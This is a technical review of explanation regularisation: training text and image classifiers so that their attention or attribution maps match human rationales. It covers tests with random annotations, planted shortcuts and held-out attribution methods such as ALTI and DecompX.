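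The test supports the part about overfitting better than the part about noise. Any strong second loss competes with the classification loss and can slow memorisation, whether or not its target is noisy. But a second loss does not always help, since spreading attention evenly gave about the same F1 as ordinary training. The useful versions all concentrate attention on particular words in each text.

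#### When random annotations hurt

Researchers had earlier found a similarly surprising result in visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Ying, Hase and Bansal report in *VISFIS* that Shrestha and colleagues replaced people's marks on the important image regions with random ones and found that the accuracy gains persisted.

The results were different for Ying and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be unsure when given only the unmarked regions, to give the unmarked regions no importance, and to match its input gradients to the human marks. When the distribution of answers shifted, human marks raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent, and random marks lowered it to 33.3 per cent. Random marks also lowered accuracy on the two datasets of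 natural photographs. Ying and colleagues had also tried supervising attention weights, but dropped the approach after poor results in early experiments.

Random annotations helped in two of these studies and hurt in the other two. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Stacey and colleagues trained on about 550,000 examples, and Ying and colleagues on 36,000 to 101,000. In the experiments by Herrewijnen and colleagues, random words helped most clearly with a few hundred examples, when overfitting is the main danger. The tasks also place different demands on the model. A network can move its attention to irrelevant words and still classify well by other routes, but it cannot learn to answer a question correctly from a random patch of the picture without picking up false patterns.

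Ying and colleagues also looked at how agreement between attribution maps and human marks relates to accuracy on individual questions. When the map scored well on erasure tests, the model's answer was correct about 90 per cent of the time if the map agreed closely with the human marks, but only about 12.5 per cent of the time if it disagreed strongly. When the map scored badly, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that a map's plausibility is informative only if the map is also faithful.

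### A shortcut made of punctuation

If attention supervision worked only by preventing overfitting, random words would work as well as human rationales against a shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by adding a punctuation shortcut to a fixed share of 500 IMDb reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark in the positive reviews to an exclamation mark, and every full stop and exclamation mark in the negative reviews to a question mark. A classifier could label these altered reviews from the punctuation alone. The random targets excluded exclamation and question marks, so neither kind of supervision rewarded attention to the shortcut.

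They tested the classifiers on reviews with the same shortcut, on clean reviews without it, and on flipped reviews, where positive ones have question marks and negative ones exclamation marks. All the BERT classifiers scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the reviews with the shortcut. The table gives their F1 on the other two test sets, with squared error as the explanation loss.

| Training reviews with the shortcut | Test reviews | No explanation loss | Human rationales | Random words |
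|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Clean | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 50% | Clean | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Clean | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When three-quarters of the reviews were altered, supervising attention with human rationales raised F1 on clean text from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words raised it only to 0.57. The gap was similar with KL divergence (0.82 against 0.62) and larger with absolute error (0.78 against 0.43). With order loss, human rationales did no better than random words (0.76 against 0.77). The content of the rationales therefore greatly affected the classifier's performance for three of the five loss functions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that supervising top-layer attention changes only the attention map.

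But the classifier still relied on the punctuation shortcut. An F1 near zero on flipped reviews means that it misclassified almost all of them, whereas a classifier that ignored punctuation would score about as well on flipped reviews as on clean ones. Even the best BERT result on flipped reviews, 0.27, is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A toy calculation shows how both results can hold at once. Let *s* be 1 for exclamation marks, −1 for question marks and 0 for ordinary punctuation, and let *w* be 1 if the words are positive and −1 if they are negative. Suppose ordinary training produces a score of 5*s*, and training with human rationales produces 5*s* + *w*, where a score above zero means "positive". For a clean positive review, the first score is 0, which is no better than a guess, and the second is 1, which is correct. For a flipped positive review, the scores are −5 and −4,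 and both are wrong. The supervised classifier uses the words, but it gives punctuation more weight, so punctuation determines the prediction whenever the two conflict.

This would also explain why the benefit on clean text is much larger when more of the reviews contain the shortcut. With 75 per cent altered, the punctuation fails to explain the labels of only 125 reviews, and the classifier has to learn the sentiment words mainly from those. In the experiments without a shortcut, BERT trained on 100 IMDb reviews showed a similar pattern with squared error: 0.57 for ordinary training, 0.71 with human rationales and 0.41 with random words. The rationales may therefore help by pointing to useful words when examples are scarce, but do little to discourage the use of anything else. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

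In the same BERT classifiers, with 75 per cent of the reviews altered, training with human rationales raised the plausibility AUC of attention from 0.49 to 0.69, but that of SHAP only from 0.54 to 0.55. F1 on clean text also rose by 0.28, although the SHAP result alone would suggest a clear case of gaming.

Without any explanation loss, DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation and still scored 0.88 on clean text when 75 per cent of the reviews were altered. Training with an absolute-error loss on human rationales raised its F1 on flipped reviews from 0.05 to 0.37, compared with 0.20 for random words. The 0.37 has a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs, so the advantage over random words is uncertain.

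When Herrewijnen and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ in the experiments with half of the reviews altered, both networks trained with human rationales did better on flipped reviews. The figures in the table may therefore understate how well attention supervision with a strong penalty can counter a shortcut.

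## Training on one attribution method and checking with others

Herrewijnen and colleagues checked their classifiers with one held-out method, SHAP. Ferreira and colleagues guided each classifier's training with top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient, then checked it with all three methods and two held-out ones, ALTI and DecompX.

### Data and training

Every classifier is a pre-trained BigBird-RoBERTa model, fine-tuned to label 6,920 movie-review sentences from SST as positive or negative. An automatic heuristic turns SST's existing annotations into one rationale per sentence. The out-of-domain tests use Movies (399 film reviews averaging 786 tokens) and 5,000 reviews each from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. Only Movies came with rationales, so Ferreira and colleagues also made Yelp-50, a set of 50 shorter Yelp reviews with rationales. They marked the evidence in five examples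 by hand, had a language model follow those examples to mark the 50 reviews, and corrected its marks where necessary.

The explanation loss is the absolute error. For joint training, they tried penalty weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and kept 1.0 for all three guided attributions because it gave the lowest classification loss. Each result is averaged over 15 random seeds, while the trials by Joshi and colleagues and by Herrewijnen and colleagues used three.

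### How ALTI and DecompX trace a prediction to words

An attention step adds up one vector from each position, and Kobayashi and colleagues judged a position's contribution by the length of its vector. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI, which instead measures how close each vector is to the total. If $y_i$ is the output at position *i*, after the residual connection and layer normalisation, and $T_i(x_j)$ is the part that comes from position *j*, then

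$$d_{ij}=\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ik})}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

Suppose the output is (4, 1), the sum of (3, 1) from "hate", (1, 2) from "this" and (0, −2) from "movie". The output has a size of 5, and the three parts lie at distances of 1, 4 and 7 from it. Subtracting each distance from 5 and replacing negative results with zero leaves 4, 1 and 0, so the contributions are 80, 20 and 0 per cent. Vector lengths would have given 43, 30 and 27 per cent, which assigns "movie" a large share even though its vector points away from the output.

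ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices of successive layers:

$$R=C_L\,C_{L-1}\cdots C_1$$

This is the rollout formula with measured contributions in place of the halved attention weights. It replaces rollout's fixed weight on the residual connection with a measured one and accounts for the value vectors, but it leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the classification head.

DecompX does not multiply shares at all. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write every hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each input token *k*, and pass each vector through the network separately:

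$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\Leftarrow k}$$

The attention step mixes these vectors using the attention weights the network computed. Layer normalisation becomes linear once its scale is fixed at the observed value. The feed-forward blocks are not linear, so for each unit DecompX draws a straight line from the origin through the point given by the unit's input and output, and uses the line's slope to divide the output among the tokens.

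DecompX divides up the output that occurred, but doesn't necessarily predict what would happen if someone deleted a word. For example, if a ReLU unit receives 3 from "hate" and −1 from "this", its input and output are both 2, so the slope is 1 and the credits are 3 and −1. If it instead receives 3 and −4, its input is −1 and its output is 0, so the slope is 0 and neither word gets any credit, even though the unit would output 3 without the −4.

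DecompX keeps whole vectors, which preserves information that ALTI loses by keeping only shares. For example, suppose position *a* holds (1, 0) from word *a* and (0, 1) from word *b*, and the next layer uses only the first number. ALTI records equal shares for the two words and passes both on. DecompX tracks both vectors through the next layer, which discards the one from *b*, so *b* gets no credit by that route. DecompX can also continue through the classification head, giving each word a positive or negative score for each class. Ferreira and colleagues use it both with and without the head.

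Judged by erasure tests, ALTI and DecompX describe ordinary classifiers fairly well. For BERT on SST, Ferrando and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.317 for ALTI, 0.207 for input times gradient and only 0.074 for rollout. Modarressi and colleagues masked the top-ranked words instead of deleting them. On the same task, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.627 with DecompX, 0.416 with ALTI and 0.310 with input times gradient. Ferreira and colleagues ran similar tests on their own unguided classifier, and DecompX and ALTI again did best.

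### Joint training

The table shows the plausibility AUC on SST's development set, multiplied by 100, so random scores give 50. Bold marks the guided attribution.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
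| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Joint training on attention more than doubled the plausibility of the attention map but barely changed that of rollout, input times gradient and both versions of DecompX. ALTI's plausibility rose by 5.5 points, but its calculation includes the top layer's attention weights, so some of this rise may just reflect the change in the guided attention map.

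Joint training on rollout or input times gradient barely changed even the guided map. The explanation loss stayed high, so this isn't gaming. The small effect may explain why Herrewijnen and colleagues saw no significant difference when they replaced top-layer attention with rollout.

Ferreira and colleagues also computed the maps at every layer and found that joint training on attention made the maps more plausible only at the top layer. This supports their suspicion that the gaming happens through mixing in the lower layers.

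A map could change without changing its AUC, because AUC only compares marked words with unmarked ones. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared the maps of guided and unguided classifiers directly, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two maps rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If two maps of "I hate this movie" rank five of the six pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, their correlation is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. Maps from unguided classifiers trained with different random seeds also differ somewhat, so the correlation between them serves as the reference level. After joint training on attention, the attention maps differed from the unguided ones by more than the unguided ones differed from each other, but the maps from the other methods mostly did not.

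### Why the two losses compete

The networks that Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone show how low each loss could go.

| Guided attribution | Explanation loss only | Joint training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Rollout | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Input times gradient | 0.349 | 0.432 | 0.358 |

Under joint training, the rollout loss ended at twice its lowest value. This is unsurprising given the objective. With a penalty weight of 1, halving the rollout loss from 0.064 to 0.032 would lower the total loss by 0.032. If the probability of the correct label also fell from 0.95 to 0.92, that gain would be cancelled, because −ln 0.92 is about 0.032 higher than −ln 0.95. The objective therefore gives little reward for matching the rationales if doing so makes the classifier even slightly less confident.

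When Ferreira and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ as high as 100, the explanation losses for attention and rollout fell to about their lowest values, but the classification loss rose. Attention needed a smaller λ than rollout and raised the classification loss less. Input times gradient showed a similar trade-off.

The trade-off suggests that the classifier was using information the rationales exclude. Some of it may be a shortcut, but some is probably legitimate evidence, since Zaidan and colleagues found plenty of such evidence in the unmarked text of movie reviews. A loss on top-layer attention can still let the classifier use that evidence through its lower layers, while a low rollout loss makes this harder.

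One detail of the set-up probably exaggerates the contrast. Ferreira and colleagues multiply the attention map by 100 and apply a softmax before they compute the loss, but apparently do not do this for rollout. If a marked word has an attention weight of 0.08 and an unmarked one 0.03, multiplying gives 8 and 3, and the softmax makes the marked word's score about 148 times the other's. A small lead in attention is then enough to remove much of the loss, so attention may have been the easier target for this reason as well.

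### Constrained training

None of the joint runs reached the bound that Ferreira and colleagues set for constrained training. Once they enforced it, the results differed widely depending on which of the three attributions they trained on. Training on attention raised its own AUC to 87.6, but DecompX fell from 57.5 to 56.8. Training on rollout raised DecompX to 81.3, and every other method in the table also changed by at least 16 points. Training on input times gradient also affected every other method, but DecompX only reached 64.8.

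The other two checks led to the same conclusion. Constrained training on rollout made the maps more plausible throughout the network, not only at the top. Rank correlations showed that attention guidance still mainly changed the attention maps, while guidance on rollout or input times gradient changed the maps of every method tested.

Judged by the held-out test, top-layer attention was gamed even when training had to satisfy its explanation loss almost completely. The results fit Ferreira and colleagues' recursive-gradient argument for rollout, and they also show that the argument matters in practice only when something forces the explanation loss down.

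### What the constraint costs

The table gives macro F1, in per cent, with standard deviations over seeds.

| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
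| Joint, input times gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Constrained training on attention did not lower the score on SST, as expected if it changed little besides the attention map. Constrained training on rollout lowered scores by 3.3 points on SST and about 2 points on Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. These drops are too large to be due to differences between seeds. The 1.4-point drop on Movies could be due to seeds, because scores there vary so much from run to run.

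Input times gradient was much worse out of domain, and the problem is larger than the table shows. Both losses fell for only about one seed in three, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra classifiers until they had 15 to report. Even among those 15, F1 on Movies had a standard deviation of 15.1 points.

Joint training on attention, by contrast, improved average F1 on all four out-of-domain sets but showed no sign of increasing reliance on the rationale. Much of the improvement comes from fewer bad runs. On Movies, for example, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one merit of explanation regularisation is that it less often produces a classifier that generalises poorly. Herrewijnen and colleagues' result with random words suggests that this benefit may not depend on the content of the rationales.

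Ferreira and colleagues also tried to identify which runs would do best on new data. Neither F1 nor plausibility on SST predicted F1 on the out-of-domain sets, and neither did plausibility on the out-of-domain reviews. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites another experiment in which guiding models with rationales did not necessarily improve out-of-domain classification.

These results don't prove that relying on marked words is harmful. The constraint required nearly the closest match the network could achieve, and a looser bound on rollout might have kept some of the change in reliance with less harm. Ferreira and colleagues raise this as an open question. Their results do rule out using a high plausibility score as a stand-in for robustness.

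### How far the transfer is family resemblance

The large rise in ALTI and DecompX under rollout guidance may not be strong evidence that the classifier relied more on the marked words, because both methods are built much like rollout. ALTI multiplies matrices across layers in the same way, and DecompX passes its vectors through the same attention weights, so changing those weights to improve the rollout map could improve the other two maps almost automatically.

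Training on attention can raise ALTI by 9 points or more without raising DecompX, which follows the computation more closely. Constrained training raised ALTI from 59.0 to 68.3, but DecompX did not rise. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the attention loss alone, ALTI reached 78.2 and DecompX fell to 53.0.

Input times gradient is a better check on rollout. It also depends on the attention weights, but it does not multiply shares across layers, and it covers the parts of the network that rollout leaves out. The next table orders the held-out methods by how much they resemble rollout.

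| Held-out method | Main difference from rollout | No explanation loss | Constrained, rollout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | Measured contributions within each layer | 59.0 | 87.9 | +28.9 |
| DecompX | Whole vectors and feed-forward blocks | 57.5 | 81.3 | +23.8 |
| DecompX with head | Classification head as well | 58.5 | 76.9 | +18.4 |
| Input times gradient | Sensitivity of the output to each word | 50.7 | 67.6 | +16.9 |

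The gain shrinks steadily as the methods become less similar to rollout, so some of the transfer probably comes from that similarity. But input times gradient, the method least like rollout, still gained 16.9 points of AUC, and its average precision rose from 50.7 to 61.8. Constrained training on input times gradient itself raised its AUC by 30.8 points, so rollout guidance achieved a little over half the gain of direct guidance.

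Networks trained on the rollout loss alone were trained without labels, and their classification heads stayed untrained because the rollout map does not depend on the head. Input times gradient still reached an AUC of 72.9 on these networks. The output of an untrained head is an arbitrary function of the final CLS state, so this suggests that the marked words had come to dominate the CLS state itself, which supports the view that rollout guidance restricts which information gets through. The result also means that a held-out map can agree well with the rationales in a network that has not learned the task.

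In the reverse direction, constrained training on input times gradient raised ALTI by 15.8 points and rollout by 15.0, but DecompX by only 7.3 without the head and 2.8 with it. Rollout still looks like the better global target, because training on it affected its least similar held-out method more than training on input times gradient affected ALTI, rollout or DecompX, and it reduced accuracy less. But its advantage is smaller than the DecompX scores alone (81.3 against 64.8) would suggest.

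Rollout works as a training target even though it did badly in the erasure tests by Ferrando and colleagues. It omits too much to get the importance of each word right, so it describes ordinary classifiers poorly. As a training target, however, it only has to make it hard for unmarked words to influence the prediction while the loss stays low.

The effect is weaker on other kinds of text. Under constrained rollout guidance, the AUC of input times gradient rose by 16.9 points on SST, by 7.3 on Yelp-50 (from 51.5 to 58.8) and by 1.2 on Movies (from 58.1 to 59.3). Movies reviews are about thirty times as long as the training sentences, which is too long for ALTI or DecompX. So there is hardly any held-out evidence that rollout guidance increased reliance on the rationale for long reviews.

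All of these results come from one task, sentiment classification, and one encoder that is small by current standards. Ferreira and colleagues think results on other tasks are unlikely to differ, because their questions apply to explanation regularisation in general. The trial by Joshi and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because the better target in that trial depended on the task. Ferreira and colleagues also did not test the guided classifiers' behaviour directly, for instance by deleting the marked words or planting a shortcut. F1 fell under rollout guidance, so the behaviour did change, but the drop does not show that the classifier now depends on the right words.

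### Criteria for faithfulness disagree

Choosing a held-out method depends on faithfulness tests, which often disagree. Ferrando and colleagues found ALTI more faithful than every gradient method on four datasets. Modarressi and colleagues masked words and used partly different datasets, and they found that input times gradient beat ALTI on MNLI (0.544 against 0.515).

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such conflicts can arise even without measurement noise. They compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency with *infidelity*, which measures how well the attribution scores predict the change in output when someone alters the input. Their example has four input features, which can stand for four words. The full text has a score of 20, and removing each word on its own lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively.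 Removing two words together can have a very different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The table gives three maps of this prediction. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each map's top two words.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
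| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion picks a different map. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any one word, but keeping only its top two words gives a score of just 1 out of 20. Removing the third map's top two words does more damage than removing the top two from either of the other maps, yet the third map gives its second-lowest score to the word whose removal does the most harm by itself.

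Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria test different claims. An attribution map might be meant to predict how the output will change, to identify words that the output depends on, or to identify words that are enough to support it. They argue that the intended use must determine which claim matters. The relevant claim for gaming is dependence, since the prediction should depend more on the marked words after training than before. Comprehensiveness comes closer to testing this than sufficiency does, although a fair test would remove the same marked words from the inputs to the guided and unguided classifiers, instead of the words each classifier's map ranks highest.

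Measures of faithfulness also disagree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, compares how different measures rank attribution methods. Some measures correlated moderately (about 0.5 to 0.65), but infidelity and another measure, monotonicity, showed no correlation with the rest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that even the same type of erasure test can rank methods differently depending on what replaces the removed features. So the evidence that ALTI and DecompX are the most faithful methods available applies only to the erasure tests and datasets used.

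### Plausibility and circuits

Another way to check a classifier is to look for its *circuit*, a small set of internal components that carries the information behind its predictions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* for classifiers that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. They used 2,762 sentences in which experts had marked the words responsible for the bias. They trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with and without a squared-error loss on top-layer attention.

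To find the circuit, they replaced the marked words with mask tokens and ran the network on the masked sentence. They then restored one attention head at a time to its state on the original sentence and measured how much the prediction changed. For this step, they used a simple classifier trained on the final CLS state instead of the network's own output head. They then restored the most influential heads together. *Retention* is the gap in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences with only those heads restored, as a share of the full network's gap. *Rescue* is the same restored gap minus the gap that remains when those heads are disrupted on the original sentences.

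The table gives the results for 30 heads. Plausibility is the highest AUC among three attention-based maps: top-layer attention, rollout and attention multiplied by its gradient.

| Model | Attention loss | Plausibility AUC | Full gap | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No | 0.583 | 0.306 | 57% | 0.091 |
| BERT-base | Yes | 0.566 | 0.120 | 57% | 0.038 |
| BERT-large | No | 0.621 | 0.016 | 92% | −0.001 |
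| BERT-large | Yes | 0.535 | 0.063 | 41% | 0.006 |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 0.687 | 0.126 | 29% | 0.035 |
| RoBERTa-base | Yes | 0.674 | 0.087 | 49% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa-large | No | 0.620 | 0.047 | 7% | 0.019 |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 0.661 | 0.071 | 3% | −0.035 |

More plausible maps did not consistently come with higher retention. RoBERTa-base without the attention loss had the most plausible maps but only 29 per cent retention, while BERT-base had less plausible maps and 57 per cent retention. Adding the attention loss raised plausibility and lowered retention in RoBERTa-large, and did the reverse in RoBERTa-base.

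These results are weaker evidence about gaming than they may seem, because the attention loss often failed to improve the map it supervised. The AUC of top-layer attention rose in both RoBERTa models but fell in both BERT models, from 0.523 to 0.476 in BERT-base. The marks were sparse, averaging 1.72 words per biased sentence, and Chen and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.5. They acknowledge that eight configurations are too few for firm conclusions about how the measures relate.

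Retention is also hard to interpret. The highest value, for BERT-large, is 92 per cent of a gap of only 0.016. Disrupting the same 30 heads left almost the whole gap in place, so they were nearly enough to reproduce it but hardly necessary. Thirty heads are 21 per cent of the 144 in a base model, but only 8 per cent of the 384 in a large one. Low retention may therefore mean that the network spreads its use of the marked words over many heads, not that it ignores them.

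## Image experiments with planted shortcuts

Attribution maps and internal components are indirect evidence of what a classifier relies on. An experimenter who plants a shortcut can test the classifier's behaviour directly, by scrambling the shortcut at test time or showing it alone. The punctuation shortcut in text was tested this way. Images allow cleaner tests because a program can cut an object out of a picture exactly.

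Dembinsky and colleagues use such images to compare two ways of training on a rationale. One trains the model's attribution map to match the rationale, and the other uses the rationale as a mask to make extra training images.

### Three shortcuts at three strengths

Each image shows a greyscale item of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, resized, rotated and pasted at a random position onto a photograph from another dataset, CIFAR-10. The classifier has to say which of ten kinds of clothing it is. The exact outline of the item, the *object mask*, takes the place of a human rationale. The shortcut is one of the following:

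- a coloured square in the upper left corner, similar to the markers and border artefacts in skin photographs
- the subject of the background photograph, so that shirts, for example, might usually appear in front of ships
- a colour tint over the whole image, similar to the differences between images from different scanners or hospitals

In the training data, the shortcut matches the correct label with a probability *p* of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. One test set keeps the same *p*. In the other, the scrambled test set, the shortcut is random and matches the label one time in ten. At *p* = 0.95, a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 95 per cent on the first test set and 10 per cent on the second.

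Dembinsky and colleagues trained two networks on 20,000 images per setting: ResNet18, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on a large set of photographs. They tried five penalty weights λ between 0.05 and 1, with five random seeds each, and kept the λ with the highest accuracy on the scrambled test set. Choosing λ this way favours guidance because it requires knowing the shortcut.

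### Four ways to use an object mask

The four objectives come from Ying and colleagues' VisFIS method. Each adds one loss, multiplied by λ, to the classification loss. In the table, *m* is the object mask, which is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere. The gradient map for the correct class, made non-negative and scaled to sum to one, is ξ.

| Objective | Loss | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
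| Alignment | $1-\cos(\xi,m)$ | A map shaped like the object |
| Invariance | $\sum_i \xi_i(1-m_i)$ | No attribution outside the object |
| Sufficiency | cross-entropy of $f(x_{\text{object}})$ with the label | The right answer from the object alone |
| Uncertainty | KL divergence between $f(x_{\text{rest}})$ and equal probabilities | No preferred answer without the object |

Alignment and Invariance are explanation losses, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty do not use an attribution map. For Sufficiency, the network also trains on images that show only the object on a plain background of average colour. For Uncertainty, a circle covers the object so that the network can't identify it from its outline.

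The two explanation losses can rank the same maps differently. In an image of four pixels with the object on the first two, a map of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 has an Invariance loss of 0.4 and an Alignment loss of 0.23. A map of 1, 0, 0, 0 has an Invariance loss of zero, because it puts no weight outside the object, but its Alignment loss is higher, at 0.29, because it puts no weight on half of the object.

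Scaling the map to sum to one also lets a network lower both losses while responding to small changes in the shortcut as strongly as before. Suppose the gradients add up to 6 on the object and 4 outside it, so the outside share is 0.4. If training raises the object total to 36 and leaves the outside total at 4, the outside share falls to 0.1. The plain gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues would not fall.

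### Accuracy when the shortcut stops working

Without guidance, the networks used the shortcuts. As *p* rose, accuracy went up on the test set with the same *p* and down on the scrambled one, most sharply for patches and colour tints.

Sufficiency helped most, raising accuracy on scrambled images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two explanation losses raised it by at most 1.6 points. Uncertainty rarely helped. The gains came mostly in settings with a strong shortcut, with no noteworthy gain on images without one. The vision transformer showed the same pattern but started from higher accuracy, so it had less room to improve.

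Several of these gains came with lower accuracy on the test set with the same *p*. That isn't necessarily a failure, because using the shortcut still raises accuracy on this test set.

Sufficiency works well for patches because the extra training images do not contain the patch, so the network can learn their labels only from the clothing. It works the same way for strong background shortcuts. An explanation loss leaves the shortcut in every training image and only discourages sensitivity to small changes in it. Heo and colleagues argue that this removes a shortcut reliably only if the network is very smooth.

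None of the four objectives works well against colour tints, because the tint also covers the object. When the stencil removes the background from a reddish image of a shirt, the shirt is still reddish, so the extra image still contains the shortcut. An attribution map shows which pixels matter but not whether their shape or their colour matters, so a network that reads the tint from the shirt's pixels can have a perfect map. Uncertainty penalises reading the tint from the background but not from the shirt. The explanation losses were more competitive with Sufficiency here, mainly because Sufficiency did worse.

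The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were used together. The combination helped in some patch settings but often caused a relatively large drop in accuracy on images with the original shortcut.

Ying and colleagues had found a different ranking in visual question answering. On computer-generated scenes with a shifted distribution of answers, Alignment alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points, Sufficiency by 4.1, Invariance by 2.1 and Uncertainty by 1.5. The shift changes which answers are common for each type of question, so no region of the picture contains the shortcut and masking parts of the picture cannot remove it. This may be why Sufficiency had no advantage over Alignment.

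They also trained on randomly chosen regions, a control missing from Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments. This added 2.3 points, more than half the gain from the marked regions. Some of the benefit of object-only training may therefore come from seeing incomplete images, regardless of which parts are missing. In the patch setting, random cut-outs would also sometimes remove the patch.

### What the classifier does with the object or the shortcut alone

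Higher accuracy on scrambled images could have causes other than less use of the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore showed each classifier two kinds of artificial image, one with only the object and one with only the shortcut, and defined its *foreground preference* as the difference in accuracy:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{object only}}-A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

The shortcut in these images always matches the label, so a classifier that relied only on the shortcut could reach 100 per cent on shortcut-only images. A negative Φ means the classifier does better with the shortcut than with the object.

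Unguided ResNet18 had a negative Φ for patches at every strength, even when the patch indicated the correct class only half the time during training. For backgrounds and tints, it relied mainly on the object at *p* = 0.5, but its reliance on the shortcut was greater at *p* = 0.95.

Sufficiency shifted ResNet18 towards the object more reliably than any other single objective, most clearly for patches and strong background shortcuts. The combined objective also produced large shifts in some of these settings, often by greatly lowering accuracy on shortcut-only images. Alignment and Invariance had smaller and less consistent effects.

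Φ can rise even when the classifier gets worse at recognising clothing. If accuracy falls from 70 to 50 per cent on object-only images and from 60 to 20 per cent on shortcut-only ones, Φ rises from 10 to 30 points. Uncertainty sometimes lowered both accuracies in this way.

The test also favours Sufficiency, whose extra training images are the same kind as the object-only test images. An unguided network has never seen clothing on a plain background, so the unfamiliar background may explain part of its low score. A network could also learn to use the object when the background is plain and the patch otherwise. Similarly, Uncertainty can teach a network to withhold its answer when the object is missing and still use the patch when the object is present. The scrambled test set is a better check because it shows the object and a misleading shortcut together, and Sufficiency did best there too.

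Ying and colleagues give another reason not to judge by such tests alone. Across their models, accuracy on the marked regions alone correlated at 0.33 with accuracy under shifted answers, compared with 0.86 for ordinary test accuracy.

### Which attribution maps improve

Dembinsky and colleagues then measured *importance mass*, the share of attribution that lies on the object. Alignment and Invariance raised it by up to 14 points on average, and Sufficiency raised it by less. For the gradient map, this is hardly an independent test, because importance mass is one minus the Invariance loss, except that attributions explain the correct class in training and the predicted class in the test.

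They repeated the measurement with five held-out attribution methods. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients showed much the same pattern as the guided gradient map. The improvements were smaller and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

The difference follows from how the methods work. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 64 noisy copies of the image. Like integrated gradients, it therefore uses the quantity that training changed, the gradient, but measures it at other inputs. Occlusion blanks out 12-by-12-pixel squares and records how much the output changes, while LIME and SHAP blank out larger segments. These are large changes to the image, and a small gradient at the original image is weak evidence about their effects.

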